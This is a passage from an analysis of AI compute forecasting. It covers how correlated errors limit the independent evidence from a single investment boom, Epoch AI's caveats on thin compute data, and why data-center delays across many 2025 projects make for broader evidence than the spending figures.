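With a correlation of 0.8, three annual errors count as 1.15 independent ones, and twelve count as 1.22. Adding companies or quarters cannot raise the number above 1.25. The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and nobody could estimate it well from a single boom, but even a correlation of 0.5 would limit the number to two.

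Epoch AI similarly warns that its data on compute are too thin to show a stable growth rate, partly because Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 before settling into growth of about 70% a year. Both *u* and *g* in the offset formula therefore come from the same short and unusual period.

The evidence on delays is broader. Projects have run late in many industries and in both good and bad markets, and the AI record includes more than a hundred separate data centers due in 2025 alone. Those data centers also share some causes of delay, such as the transformer shortage, but permits, weather and contractors differ from site to site.

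The higher spending in 2026 continues the same boom, so it adds little independent evidence about what happens when demand weakens. In a downturn, *u* could fall below 1 while projects already under construction still opened late. A forecast that had dropped the discount for delays would then be too high for both reasons.
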